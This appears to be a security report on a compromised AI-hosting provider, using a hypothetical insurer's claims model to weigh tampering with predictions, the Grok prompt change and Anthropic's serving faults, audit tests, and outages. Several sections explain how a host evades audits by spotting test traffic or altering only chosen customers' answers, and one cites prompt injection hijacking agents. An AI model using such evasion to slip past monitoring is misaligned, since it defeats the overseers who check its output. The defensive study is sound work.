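At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate code then selects one. An attacker who controls that code can make it select any token, such as "pay", regardless of the probabilities. An attacker at the gateway can instead edit the finished text.

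If the attacker changes only the decision, the explanation below it will still support refusal. A human reader might notice the mismatch, but software that reads only the word "pay" won't. The serving software may also log the original output, which the attacker would then have to rewrite.

### Indiscriminate and targeted changes

An indiscriminate change affects all requests or a random share of them. A dishonest provider makes this kind of change when it substitutes a cheaper model, and a saboteur makes it to ruin the service's reputation. A targeted change affects only the requests the attacker cares about.

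Suppose ten of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims belong to a fraud ring, and the attacker makes the service pay all ten. At $20,000 a claim, the ring collects $200,000 a day, but the ten altered decisions lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage point. If the model is normally right on 95% of claims, the daily number of correct decisions has a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone (√(10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05)), so a loss of ten is well within normal variation.

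A limit on the average distance would also miss this. Even if all ten altered claims have the maximum distance of 1, the average over the day is 0.001, a tenth of the permitted 0.01. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by applying the limit to each request separately. But a customer who tests a sample of answers measures something close to an average, so the guarantee is stronger than what most customers can verify.

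After 100 days, the ring has 1,000 altered decisions, while chance accounts for a variation of only about 218. But the insurer would notice this only if it learned the correct decision on every claim and knew the model's normal accuracy very precisely. A change of season or a new type of policy could easily change accuracy by as much.

O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes how an insider could change the code that scores applications so that it approves any application with a very unlikely combination of details, such as an applicant aged 0 who has lived at the same address for 99 years. Ordinary applications never trigger the rule, and most tests don't either. The insider could also add a rule that quietly denies good outcomes to a particular group.

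For conventional predictive models, the article suggests rejecting impossible combinations of data and keeping the scoring code under version control, which records every change. It doesn't test either defense. Both are weaker on a fully compromised platform, because an attacker can trigger altered predictions with a plausible phrase instead of an impossible age, and version control helps only if the attacker can't alter the code after it leaves the repository.

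### When answers trigger actions

The attacker has to produce a convincing answer if an employee reads each recommendation before the insurer pays. If the insurer's software pays automatically when the recommendation is "pay", the attacker only has to change one word, and the money may have passed through several accounts before anyone looks at the claim.

An attacker can do more harm when the model operates as an agent, meaning that software acts on its output, for example by sending a file or making a transfer. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a shift from wrong text to wrong actions. They cite InjecAgent, a test in which instructions hidden in outside content hijacked an agent based on GPT-4 in 24% of cases, with data theft among the results. Those attackers had to trick the model, but an attacker who controls the platform can write a transfer request directly, and the customer's software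 will carry it out with the customer's permissions. A break-in at the provider can therefore lead to actions on systems the provider has never had access to.

The insurer can limit this with fixed rules in its own software. For example, the software could pay only into the policyholder's account on file, never pay above the policy limit, and send any claim over $10,000 to an employee. Progent, one of the defences that Zhou and colleagues review, enforces detailed permissions of this kind on an agent's actions. Another, CaMeL, has a trusted model write a program from the user's request and prevents outside content from changing the program's steps. That works against hidden instructions in a web page, but not if the attacker also controls the trusted model.

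Fixed rules wouldn't stop the fraud ring if its claims were for $9,000 each and went to genuine policyholders' accounts. But the rules would cap the loss on each claim, and the attacker can't remove them from the provider's side.

### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. These subjects included baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service (Newsday with the Associated Press, 2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

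In a statement published the next day and reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had bypassed its review process and directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

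Newsday writes that an employee made the change. xAI's statement only implies this, and the company did not name anyone or publish the altered text. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but this is weak evidence because a chatbot has no direct information about who edits its prompt. Newsday also reports an earlier case from February 2025, when an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone. That change told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

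The May change was easy to notice because it affected many unrelated conversations. Golbeck suspected that somebody had written a fixed response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If she was right, the change was meant to be targeted. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have drawn much less attention, and users might have taken the replies for the model's usual opinion.

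Publishing the prompts proved a limited safeguard. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update made on the night of 7 July to code that runs before the bot. Wccftech quotes xAI's statement that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and reports that it lasted 16 hours. xAI also quoted a line of the prompt that had contributed to the problem, but Willison, a software developer, pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI's staff updated that history by hand, so it did not prove which prompt the service was using.

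### The faults in Claude's serving software in 2025

Anthropic unintentionally degraded the answers of its Claude models without changing a prompt. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to faults in the infrastructure that serves the models.

From 5 August, one fault misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the correction across its own platform on 16 September. The fault affected a much smaller share of requests on other companies' clouds, at most 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

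The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others got none.

Another fault, which began on 25 August, made some servers give high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit. Users who wrote in English sometimes found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, or obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

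The remaining fault was in the code that picks the next token, and it is close to what an attacker might do on purpose. The code used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. Suppose the insurer's model gives "refuse" a probability of 97% and "pay" 3%. If the code drops "refuse", "pay" is the only candidate left, even though the model calculated both probabilities correctly.

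Anthropic confirmed this fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and because the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. All this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check the percentages. Still, it is good evidence that serving software alone can change a model's answers for weeks, even at a well-resourced provider. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, and an attacker who altered ten chosen answers a day would be much harder to find.

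### Reviewing past decisions

Once the insurer learns of tampering, it has to find out which past decisions were wrong. Restoring the genuine model corrects future decisions only.

#### Setting the period

The review needs a start date, an end date and a list of affected models, and even an honest provider may revise all three. Anthropic's postmortem dates the faulty token-picking code to both 25 August and 26 August. It says the company withdrew the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but an earlier notice quoted by Willison (2025) gives 5 September as the end of the fault. Anthropic's running incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September. Using the widest dates is safer, although each extra day gives the insurer another 10,000 claims to review.

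An attacker who controls the logs can make any start date unreliable, so the insurer should go back to the last day it has independent evidence that the service worked properly. This might be the day it last ran a batch of claims on its own copy of the model and compared the decisions.

#### Running the claims again

Suppose the period is 30 days, or 300,000 claims. The insurer runs those claims with the original instructions and settings on a copy of the model that never left its control. It must take the claims from its own records, because the provider's logs may contain the sentence that the attacker added.

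Some decisions will differ without any tampering. If ordinary randomness changes 1% of decisions between runs, the insurer will find about 3,000 harmless differences along with the 300 decisions that the attacker altered. To tell them apart, it can run each of these 3,300 claims through the trusted copy another 20 times. If the copy refuses a claim all 20 times, the genuine model would probably pay it at most about one time in seven, so the original payment deserves a close look. Employees still have to make the final judgement, but they have 3,300 claims to consider instead of 300,000.

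At the normal pace of 10,000 claims a day, the first run would take another month. The insurer could begin with the largest payments and with accounts that received several. O'Reilly suggests looking for unusually favourable results among employees, consultants and contractors, which would help if the attacker is an insider. The insurer needs to check refusals as carefully as payments, because an attacker may have targeted honest claimants, some of whom will have accepted the decision without complaint.

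#### The records this requires

For each claim, the insurer should keep:

- the full text and any attached documents, exactly as sent
- the instructions, the settings and the model version it requested
- the time and the request's identifying number
- the complete answer, exactly as received
- the number of tokens on the bill

The provider must not have credentials for the storage where the insurer keeps these records. Uber and Cursor both lost data from storage that Fireworks had credentials to access. The records are also sensitive, but an insurer has to store its claims anyway.

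Public services sometimes have such records by accident. Journalists and users saved screenshots of Grok's replies about South Africa before the replies disappeared from X.

A customer who rents a proprietary model has no trusted copy of it. The customer can rerun old requests after the provider has repaired the service, but must rely on the same provider, which may have retired that version of the model. Jin and colleagues propose a better record. While the model answers a request, the provider computes hashes of the intermediate results between groups of layers and sends them to the customer. The customer can later choose a request to check. A hardware-protected area of a processor then repeats part of the calculation and compares it with the stored results, without revealing the weights to the customer.

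The attacker can't change hashes that the customer already holds. They can delete the stored intermediate results, which would prevent the check, but missing results would be suspicious. The method also works only if the provider adopted it before the attack, since nobody can create these hashes afterwards for answers the service has already given.

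## Whether customers can detect altered predictions

A customer can test a hosted model from outside for a few cents and often find out whether the provider has swapped it for another one. But these tests will almost certainly miss ten altered decisions among 10,000, so the insurer has to recheck decisions on its real claims to find them.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

In an output audit, the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. Because the model's answers vary randomly, one pair proves very little.

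Suppose the insurer sends one doubtful claim 100 times to the service and 100 times to its own copy of the model. If the copy returns "pay" 20 times and the service 25 times, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the service returns "pay" 45 times, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 1,000 audits. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging an unaltered service, and auditors usually set it at about 5%. Its detection rate, or power, is the chance of flagging an altered one.

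For longer answers, the auditor needs a way to measure how similar two texts are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing*, use a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the service, y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, and k measures the similarity of two answers by how many character positions match. E means the average over many answers. If the service's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the reference answers, the discrepancy is large. To learn how large it could get by chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this several hundred times.

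Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which one provider serves one model) that served Meta's Llama models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) and *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) both report that eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights. Gao and colleagues' paper first appeared in October 2024, and the market has changed a great deal since.

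### Why a difference doesn't prove tampering

A failed test shows only that the service and the reference copy behave differently, and the cause can be trivial. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran Gao's kind of test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it flagged the service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the character-by-character comparison. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

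Parikh's October 2026 audit shows how hard the remaining cases can be to settle. Parikh asked 96 endpoints for 13 open models to give one-word answers to questions such as "Name a poet", and compared the answers with profiles of 94 known models. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20. Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model.

One of the other four was labeled Kimi K2.5, but its answers resembled those of its predecessor, Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other providers of K2.5, their answers resembled K2's too, so this provider had probably turned off reasoning. Mistral's own service was another mismatch. It may have been running a newer model under an older name or adding a short fixed text to every prompt. A DeepSeek endpoint resembled different models on different days. Parikh did not resolve the Mistral or DeepSeek cases.

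The strongest case was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that answered like Google's Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma in two of three samples. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, the same as Gemma endpoints, while other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter, the marketplace that listed the endpoint, reproduced the counts, and the endpoint disappeared from its list within a week. The responses and token counts are good evidence that Gemma was answering, but they don't show whether someone substituted it deliberately or misconfigured a server.

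Added system prompts are a common cause of false alarms. Parikh cites a study, AgentProv, in which 44% of 75 endpoints departed from the official prompt format, some by adding instructions. When a prompt was added, Gao's test wrongly rejected unaltered models 67% of the time, and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues did so 53% of the time. The insurer is in a better position than these auditors because its contract can fix the instructions and settings, which it can then use with its own copy of the model.

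### Newer tests

#### Ranking each answer

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one to the service only once, so a dishonest host is less likely to notice it. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the reference copy. At each token in an answer, the reference model ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a higher score means the answer used less likely tokens.

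The auditor next calculates r, the share of the 100 reference answers that score below the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test measures how far the values of r for all n prompts depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would lie if the values were perfectly spaced. A large ω² means that the service's answers are too often unusual, or too often typical.

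Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0 and 100% of a model's answers with answers from a changed version, and averaged the detection rate over all shares. For models compressed from 16 to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit versions it was between 5% and 13%, barely more than the false-alarm rate. A provider could therefore halve the memory that the insurer's model uses with little risk that this test would detect it, although such a small change would probably alter few decisions. The test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules much more often, with an average between 86% and 90%.

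#### Asking for a random number

Bruckner's test doesn't require access to the model's weights. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each is biased towards different answers. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. The full test uses ten such tasks in each of four languages. The auditor counts how often each answer occurs and compares the counts with those from a trusted deployment of the claimed model. The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

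Bruckner collected these fingerprints for 165 models and reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight. This is the error rate at the cut-off where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts different ones.

Those figures compare answers from the same mix of providers. When different providers served the same model, the typical distance rose from 0.14 to 0.23, while the typical distance between different models was 0.46. In ten of 34 comparisons between providers of the same model, the two versions were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner points out that updated weights, permitted compression or caching could explain such gaps. The method also works best when a host replaces the model entirely, because sending only a tenth of requests to another model shifts the answer counts only slightly.

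#### Allowing for honest settings

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish honest differences in settings from substitution. The idea is that a different setting makes all the answers slightly more or less surprising, whereas a host that replaces one answer in ten produces a few answers that remain odd after the auditor corrects for the general shift.

For each answer, the auditor calculates

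z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

s_t is the surprise of token t, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. H_t is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ_t² is the variance. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the whole answer is more surprising than a typical one. All these quantities depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The auditor tries 151 temperatures, keeps the one that brings the total of the z scores closest to zero, and counts the answers with z above 3.

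The auditor flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran honest copies of the model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including different temperatures, number formats, default prompts and repetition penalties. They chose a threshold that would rarely flag any of these copies, which came to between 5 and 8 unusual answers out of 200. The test's results depend heavily on which configurations are included. When they left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

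The more honest configurations a test accepts, the harder it is to detect dishonest changes. With the same broad set of configurations, the tests of Gao and of Zhu detected none of the cases in which a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers. This is weak evidence about which test is best, because Mei and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with adapted versions of their rivals' tests. Mei's own test detected the previous release of a Qwen model at most 7% of the time when that release came from the developer's platform and wrote long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

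| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests and cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from the auditor's own copy | 39–64% for 4-bit versions and 5–13% for 8-bit ones, averaged over all shares | Set at 5% |
| Single-token fingerprint (Bruckner) | A trusted deployment to query | About 120 requests, or 240 for a few cents at most | Misses 10.6% of different models with 120 requests and 9.5% with 240 | The same percentages, by definition |
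| *API-TAIL* (Mei and colleagues) | The weights | 200 requests for under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on a GPU | With 10% of answers replaced, at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints presumed honest |

Because the insurer holds its own weights, it can use any of these tests to find out with fairly little effort whether a provider has replaced the model outright to cut costs.

### How many checks catch a rare alteration

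Suppose the host alters a share q of all answers, chosen at random, and the insurer makes n independent checks, each of which always recognises an altered answer. One check finds nothing with probability 1 − q, so all n find nothing with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of catching at least one alteration is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

The fraud ring from the earlier example has ten altered claims among the day's 10,000, so q is 0.001. The insurer then has a 63% chance of catching at least one alteration with 1,000 checks, and a 95% chance with 3,000. In general, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/q checks, so if the attacker alters a tenth as many answers, the insurer needs ten times as many checks for the same chance.

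Real checks also miss some alterations. If each check detects an altered answer with probability d, the chance of detecting at least one in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − qd)^n. When d is 0.5, that chance is 39% with 1,000 checks and 78% with 3,000.

The tests in the table aren't designed to recognise individual altered answers. At the ring's rate, only about 18% of 200-request batches would contain even one altered answer, and *API-TAIL* flags a service only after at least six unusual answers.

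### How a host can defeat an audit

The formula assumes that the host alters answers regardless of who is asking. The fraud ring's attacker alters only the answers about the ring's claims, so q is zero for the insurer's test prompts, and the chance of detection is zero however many test prompts the insurer sends.

A host can also recognise audits and behave well during them. *PublicCheck* considers a dishonest provider that trains a program to pick out test queries and then answers them falsely. Its defence, designed for image classifiers, generates test images that look like ordinary ones and uses each set only once. The system detected every modified model in its experiments with fewer than ten queries. Its test images lie close to the boundaries between categories, where a change to the model is likely to alter some of the labels. But if the attacker leaves the model alone and adds a rule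 that affects only the ring's claims, none of the test images' labels change.

The tests for language models have similar weaknesses. According to Parikh, a provider could cheat on the public one-word questions by sending them to the genuine model, putting the expected answers in a hidden prompt, or training a cheaper model to imitate those answers. Keeping a secret stock of questions might help, but Parikh hasn't tested this defence or the three ways of cheating. Bruckner argues that an auditor can reword the questions endlessly, but leaves testing this to future work. Zhu and colleagues use natural prompts, which are harder to spot, but haven't tried their method against a host that knows how it works.

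The attacker may not need to study the wording, because they can see which account sent each request. They could use the genuine model to answer every auditor's account and alter only the insurer's answers. Public audits such as Parikh's are therefore weak evidence about the service any particular customer receives. If the insurer audits the service itself, it should send the tests from its normal account, mixed in with real claims and in the same format.

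### Rechecking real claims on a trusted copy

The insurer can do better by waiting until the host has answered its real claims, then choosing at random which ones to check. The attacker has to decide whether to alter each claim without knowing which will be checked, so the sampling arithmetic holds even though the attacker chose the targets carefully.

The insurer could rerun a random 3,000 of the day's 10,000 claims on its own copy of the model. Each of the ring's ten claims has a 70% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. At the normal pace of seven claims a minute, the rerun takes about seven hours. Rerunning only 100 claims a day takes about 14 minutes and has about a 95% chance of sampling at least one altered claim within 30 days, but the ring could collect $6 million in that time.

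The insurer can do better than a random sample by rerunning the largest payments. If 500 of the day's decisions are payments above $10,000, it can rerun all of them in just over an hour, including all ten of the ring's $20,000 claims. It still needs a random sample of the rest, because the ring could switch to smaller claims and another attacker might want honest claims refused.

#### Harmless differences

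The trusted copy will not reproduce every answer. The usual way to reduce variation is to set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, but small numerical differences between machines can still change the result. Bruckner found that, at temperature zero, a single provider's answers to a one-word prompt were all the same in 90% of cases. This fell to 84.5% when Bruckner pooled providers. Parikh cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, also at temperature zero, gave 80 different completions to 1,000 identical requests.

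The insurer can ignore differences in wording and compare only the decisions. With the same 1% of ordinary variation as before, the 3,000 reruns will turn up about 30 harmless mismatches and three altered decisions. Running each of these cases another 20 times, as in the review of past decisions, takes about an hour and a half.

Rechecking usually finds fraud after the insurer has paid the claim. The insurer could hold back payments until the trusted copy gives the same prediction, but if it does this for every claim, it is running the whole service itself and has little reason to pay a host.

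### Comparing independent hosts

If the insurer sends each claim to two hosts, it can compare their decisions before it pays. An attacker who controls one host can cause a disagreement but can't get a fraudulent claim paid unless the other host approves it too. With only two hosts, the insurer can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree, so an employee or the insurer's own copy of the model has to decide.

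*Dropbear* automates this with enough machines to outvote the dishonest ones. It uses 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f dishonest ones, so tolerating one takes four machines and tolerating five takes sixteen. The machines belong to different model owners and run different models for the same task. They accept a result only if enough of them agree within a set tolerance, and the client receives a signed certificate of the agreement.

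In tests on image classification, a single machine that altered its predictions could still lower the system's accuracy. A group of four strong models classified 79.9% of images correctly when no machine altered its predictions, and between 75.3% and 76.9% when one did. A weaker group fell from 70.0% to between 63.0% and 66.3%. At peak load, *Dropbear* handled about 1,000 requests a second with a delay of nearly half a second. An existing system without these checks used a quarter as many machines and handled about 800 requests a second with a delay of 50 milliseconds. The main drawback of *Dropbear* is the extra machines it needs, since every request runs on four models instead of one.

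For the insurer, the same arrangement would also mean giving its 140 gigabytes of weights to four companies, any of which could leak them. *Dropbear* avoids this because each owner keeps its own model on its own machines. To do the same, the insurer would have to find other companies with suitable claims models, and it would probably do better with one host and its own copy. Comparison also fails if the hosts aren't independent, for example if they rent servers from the same cloud company and the attacker controls it.

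### Records that the provider can't revise

The hash records that Jin and colleagues propose don't require the customer to hold the weights. The customer picks groups of layers to check, and protected hardware on the provider's side recalculates them. If the attacker tampered with k groups and the customer checks a share π of all groups, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − π)^k

If the attacker tampered with 100 of 1,000 groups, checking ten gives about a 65% chance of finding a tampered one. Replacing the whole model affects every group, so checking any single group would expose it. A careful attacker would change the results in just one group. If the insurer's model has 80 layers in groups of four, checking one of the 20 groups gives only a 5% chance of finding the change, even when the insurer has picked a claim whose prediction was altered. Choosing fewer claims and checking every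 group for each is safer.

The provider has to send its hashes before it learns which groups the customer will check. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until a long job has finished before starting the checks, because otherwise the host can watch when the protected hardware starts up and learn the customer's habits.

The repeated calculation never matches the original exactly, so the checker has to allow a small error. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with two bytes per value, whose rounding errors are about as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore consider float32, which uses four bytes, to be the minimum for checking answers. For the insurer, this would double the size of the weights to 280 gigabytes and require at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of two.

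They also argue that exploiting the rounding errors is difficult in practice, because the attacker would have to calculate a suitable change while the customer waits for an answer. This is reasonable for ordinary requests, but a fraud ring writes its own claims, so an attacker who has copied the model could do the calculation days in advance.

Recording and checking both add overhead. In tests on fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, recording increased the running time by 11% to 28%. Answering requests is a different kind of work, so the insurer shouldn't assume the same overhead.

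### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust any hardware on the platform. The provider first commits to a set of weights, for example by publishing a hash of them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that answer from that input. The customer can check the proof without learning anything about the weights, and an attacker who controls every server still can't forge one. The customer also has to confirm that the input named in the proof is the claim it sent, because the proof could be valid for a version of the claim with a sentence added by the attacker.

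Such proofs are still too slow for everyday use with large models. Jin and colleagues estimated in 2026 that producing one takes thousands of times as much work as running the model, and gave the example of up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. They cite two systems for the general estimate: zkGPT, published in 2025, and the system that the 15-minute example comes from. Newer systems may be faster.

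At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 one-word decisions would take 2,500 hours, so the insurer would need more than 100 proving machines running day and night. The insurer's model is also over five times larger than the one in the example. Proving a random sample would be more realistic, since a hundred proofs a day would take 25 hours on one machine. For this to work, the insurer would have to choose the claims after receiving the answers, and the provider would have to keep what it needed to prove them.

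### Checks that need no help from the provider

A customer who holds the weights, such as the insurer or anyone who uses an open model, can run all the output audits, recheck past decisions and compare hosts without the provider's help. They need suitable GPUs for a few hours at a time and their own record of every request and answer.

A customer who rents a proprietary model has fewer options, because the rank-based test, *API-TAIL* and rerunning old requests on a trusted copy all require the weights. If the customer buys the model through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's single-token fingerprint with one taken from the developer's own service. Some proprietary models, such as Claude, are available from several clouds, so the customer can also compare decisions between hosts.

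If a model is available only through the developer's platform and an attacker controls that platform, customers can check for changes only by comparing new answers with ones they saved earlier. Parikh retested 14 models after intervals of weeks to three months and found that each model's most common one-word answer was unchanged for 89% of questions, so a sudden large change would stand out. However, an ordinary model update could cause the same change, and a customer who first tests the service after the attack has no earlier answers to compare.

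Customers cannot add auditable records or cryptographic proofs without the provider's cooperation, but can require them in the contract.

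## Withholding or destroying the service

An attacker who controls the platform can stop sending answers, and customers can't prevent this by checking the answers they receive. Stopping the service takes less skill than copying a model or altering its predictions, since the attacker only has to switch off a server or delete a file.

### Five kinds of denial

An attacker can stop all service, refuse selected customers, slow the answers down, demand a ransom, or delete the model along with its backups.

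| Harm | What the customer notices | Can it pass for an ordinary fault? |
|---|---|---|
| All service stops | Errors within a minute or so | Yes, often for hours |
| Selected customers refused | Errors for those customers, while everyone else gets normal service | Yes, as a billing problem or a mistaken block |
| Answers slow down | Longer waits | Yes, as heavy load |
| Ransom demanded | A message from the attacker | No |
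| Model and backups deleted | Perhaps nothing until a server restarts or somebody needs the backup | Yes, as an administrator's mistake |

The insurer sends seven claims a minute, so its software would detect a complete stop almost at once, but it couldn't identify the cause. Even the operator may misidentify it at first. Threema, a Swiss messaging service, initially described its outage of August 2026 as a network problem at the company housing its servers. According to ThaiCERT's *Large-Scale DDoS Attack Causes Widespread Threema Service Outage* (2026), it later confirmed that attackers had flooded its systems with traffic from many sources. An attack and a fault can also cause an outage together. In *Incident Report*, Saraceno and Walton blame several days of sporadic outages at Railway, an application hosting company, on hostile traffic that arrived while cut fibre cables had reduced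 the network's capacity.

Selective refusal is harder to recognise because other customers see nothing wrong. An attacker could add the insurer to a list of abusive accounts, and the provider's public status page would probably still report normal service. Plushcap's *Incident Report* (2026) summarises an accidental case, in which Railway's anti-abuse system shut down legitimate customers' programs, affecting about 3% of its fleet.

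Even a modest slowdown can do damage. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 claims a day and an attacker cuts the platform's daily capacity from 12,000 claims to 9,000. Every claim still gets an answer eventually, but the queue grows by 1,000 a day. After 30 days it holds 30,000 claims, and a new claim waits more than three days. Slowness can also be a side effect of an attack with another purpose. In December 2025 Railway's engineers received an alert about poor performance across the fleet, and Dunnagan and Chen (2025) report that it took them 35 minutes to trace the problem to unusually high processor use. Plushcap's *Incident Report* (2025) attributes the high use to intruders who had broken into customers' programs and were mining cryptocurrency with them.

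Ransom demands are the easiest form of this attack to recognise. CFCS, the Danish government's cyber security centre, contrasts them with espionage, in which attackers try to stay hidden. But the preparation is harder to notice, because attackers usually try to stop the backup systems before they encrypt anything.

Deletion may go unnoticed the longest, because a model already loaded into GPU memory can keep answering after its files are deleted, until the server restarts. A mistake can look much like an attack. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly took down the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members, in 2024.

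### Why nothing can force a host to answer

Every proof, hash and signature in an audit is evidence about an answer the customer has received. If no answer comes, the customer has nothing to check. The customer also can't prove that the host received the request, because they can't tell whether the host ignored it or the network lost it.

Encryption doesn't help either, because it controls who can read data and has no effect on whether a machine keeps running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a system that is designed to stop the platform's administrators from reading the weights but can't stop them from deleting the running model, cutting off its network or refusing to start it.

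A contract can make the provider pay for downtime, which gives an honest provider a good reason to restore service quickly. That doesn't deter an intruder, and compensation doesn't get the insurer's claims decided. The insurer's only real remedy is to be able to run the model elsewhere. During Threema's outage, for example, organisations that ran its software on their own servers were unaffected.

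### Backups that the attacker could reach

Two hosting companies lost most of their customers' data despite having backups, because the attackers could reach the backups from the same administrative systems as the originals. Neither company hosted AI models, but model weights are also stored as files and could be lost the same way.

Code Spaces stored software developers' code on rented Amazon servers. According to the company's notice, reproduced in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014), on 17 June 2014 somebody flooded its servers with traffic, entered its Amazon control panel and left messages that led to a demand for a large fee. The intruder didn't have the private keys needed to log in to the machines themselves. When staff changed the panel's passwords, the intruder used spare logins created earlier and began deleting things at random.

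An attacker needed only access to Code Spaces' control plane to destroy most of its data, backups and machine configurations within 12 hours, including some or all of what the company called its offsite backups. Code Spaces announced that it would stop trading because it couldn't afford the cost of the incident and the refunds it expected to owe.

CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, lost its customers' data on 18 August 2023. LowEndBox's *Danish Cloud Hosting Provider, CloudNordic, Loses All Client Data After Ransomware Attack* (2023) translates the company's notice. The company believed that some servers already had a hidden infection when it moved them to another data centre. During the move, staff connected servers that had been on separate networks to the internal network used to manage all its servers. The attackers used that network to reach the administration and backup systems,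 then encrypted every server's disks and both sets of backups.

The attackers demanded six bitcoins, about $156,000, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack* (2023). CloudNordic said it could not and would not pay. It offered customers empty servers and suggested they rebuild their websites from their own backups or from the Internet Archive's public copies. A customer hosting a private model would have needed its own backup, because there would be no public copy.

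CERT-EU (2019), the cyber security team of the European Union's institutions, notes that cloud contracts usually make the customer responsible for backups. CFCS recommends keeping backups separate from the systems in use, with one copy offline, and testing that they can be restored. For the insurer, this means storing a copy of the weights where neither the provider's credentials nor the insurer's everyday accounts can be used to delete it. Somebody could steal this copy too, so the insurer should encrypt it and keep the key somewhere else. It also needs a second copy of the key, because the backup would be useless without the key.

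### The insurer's recovery

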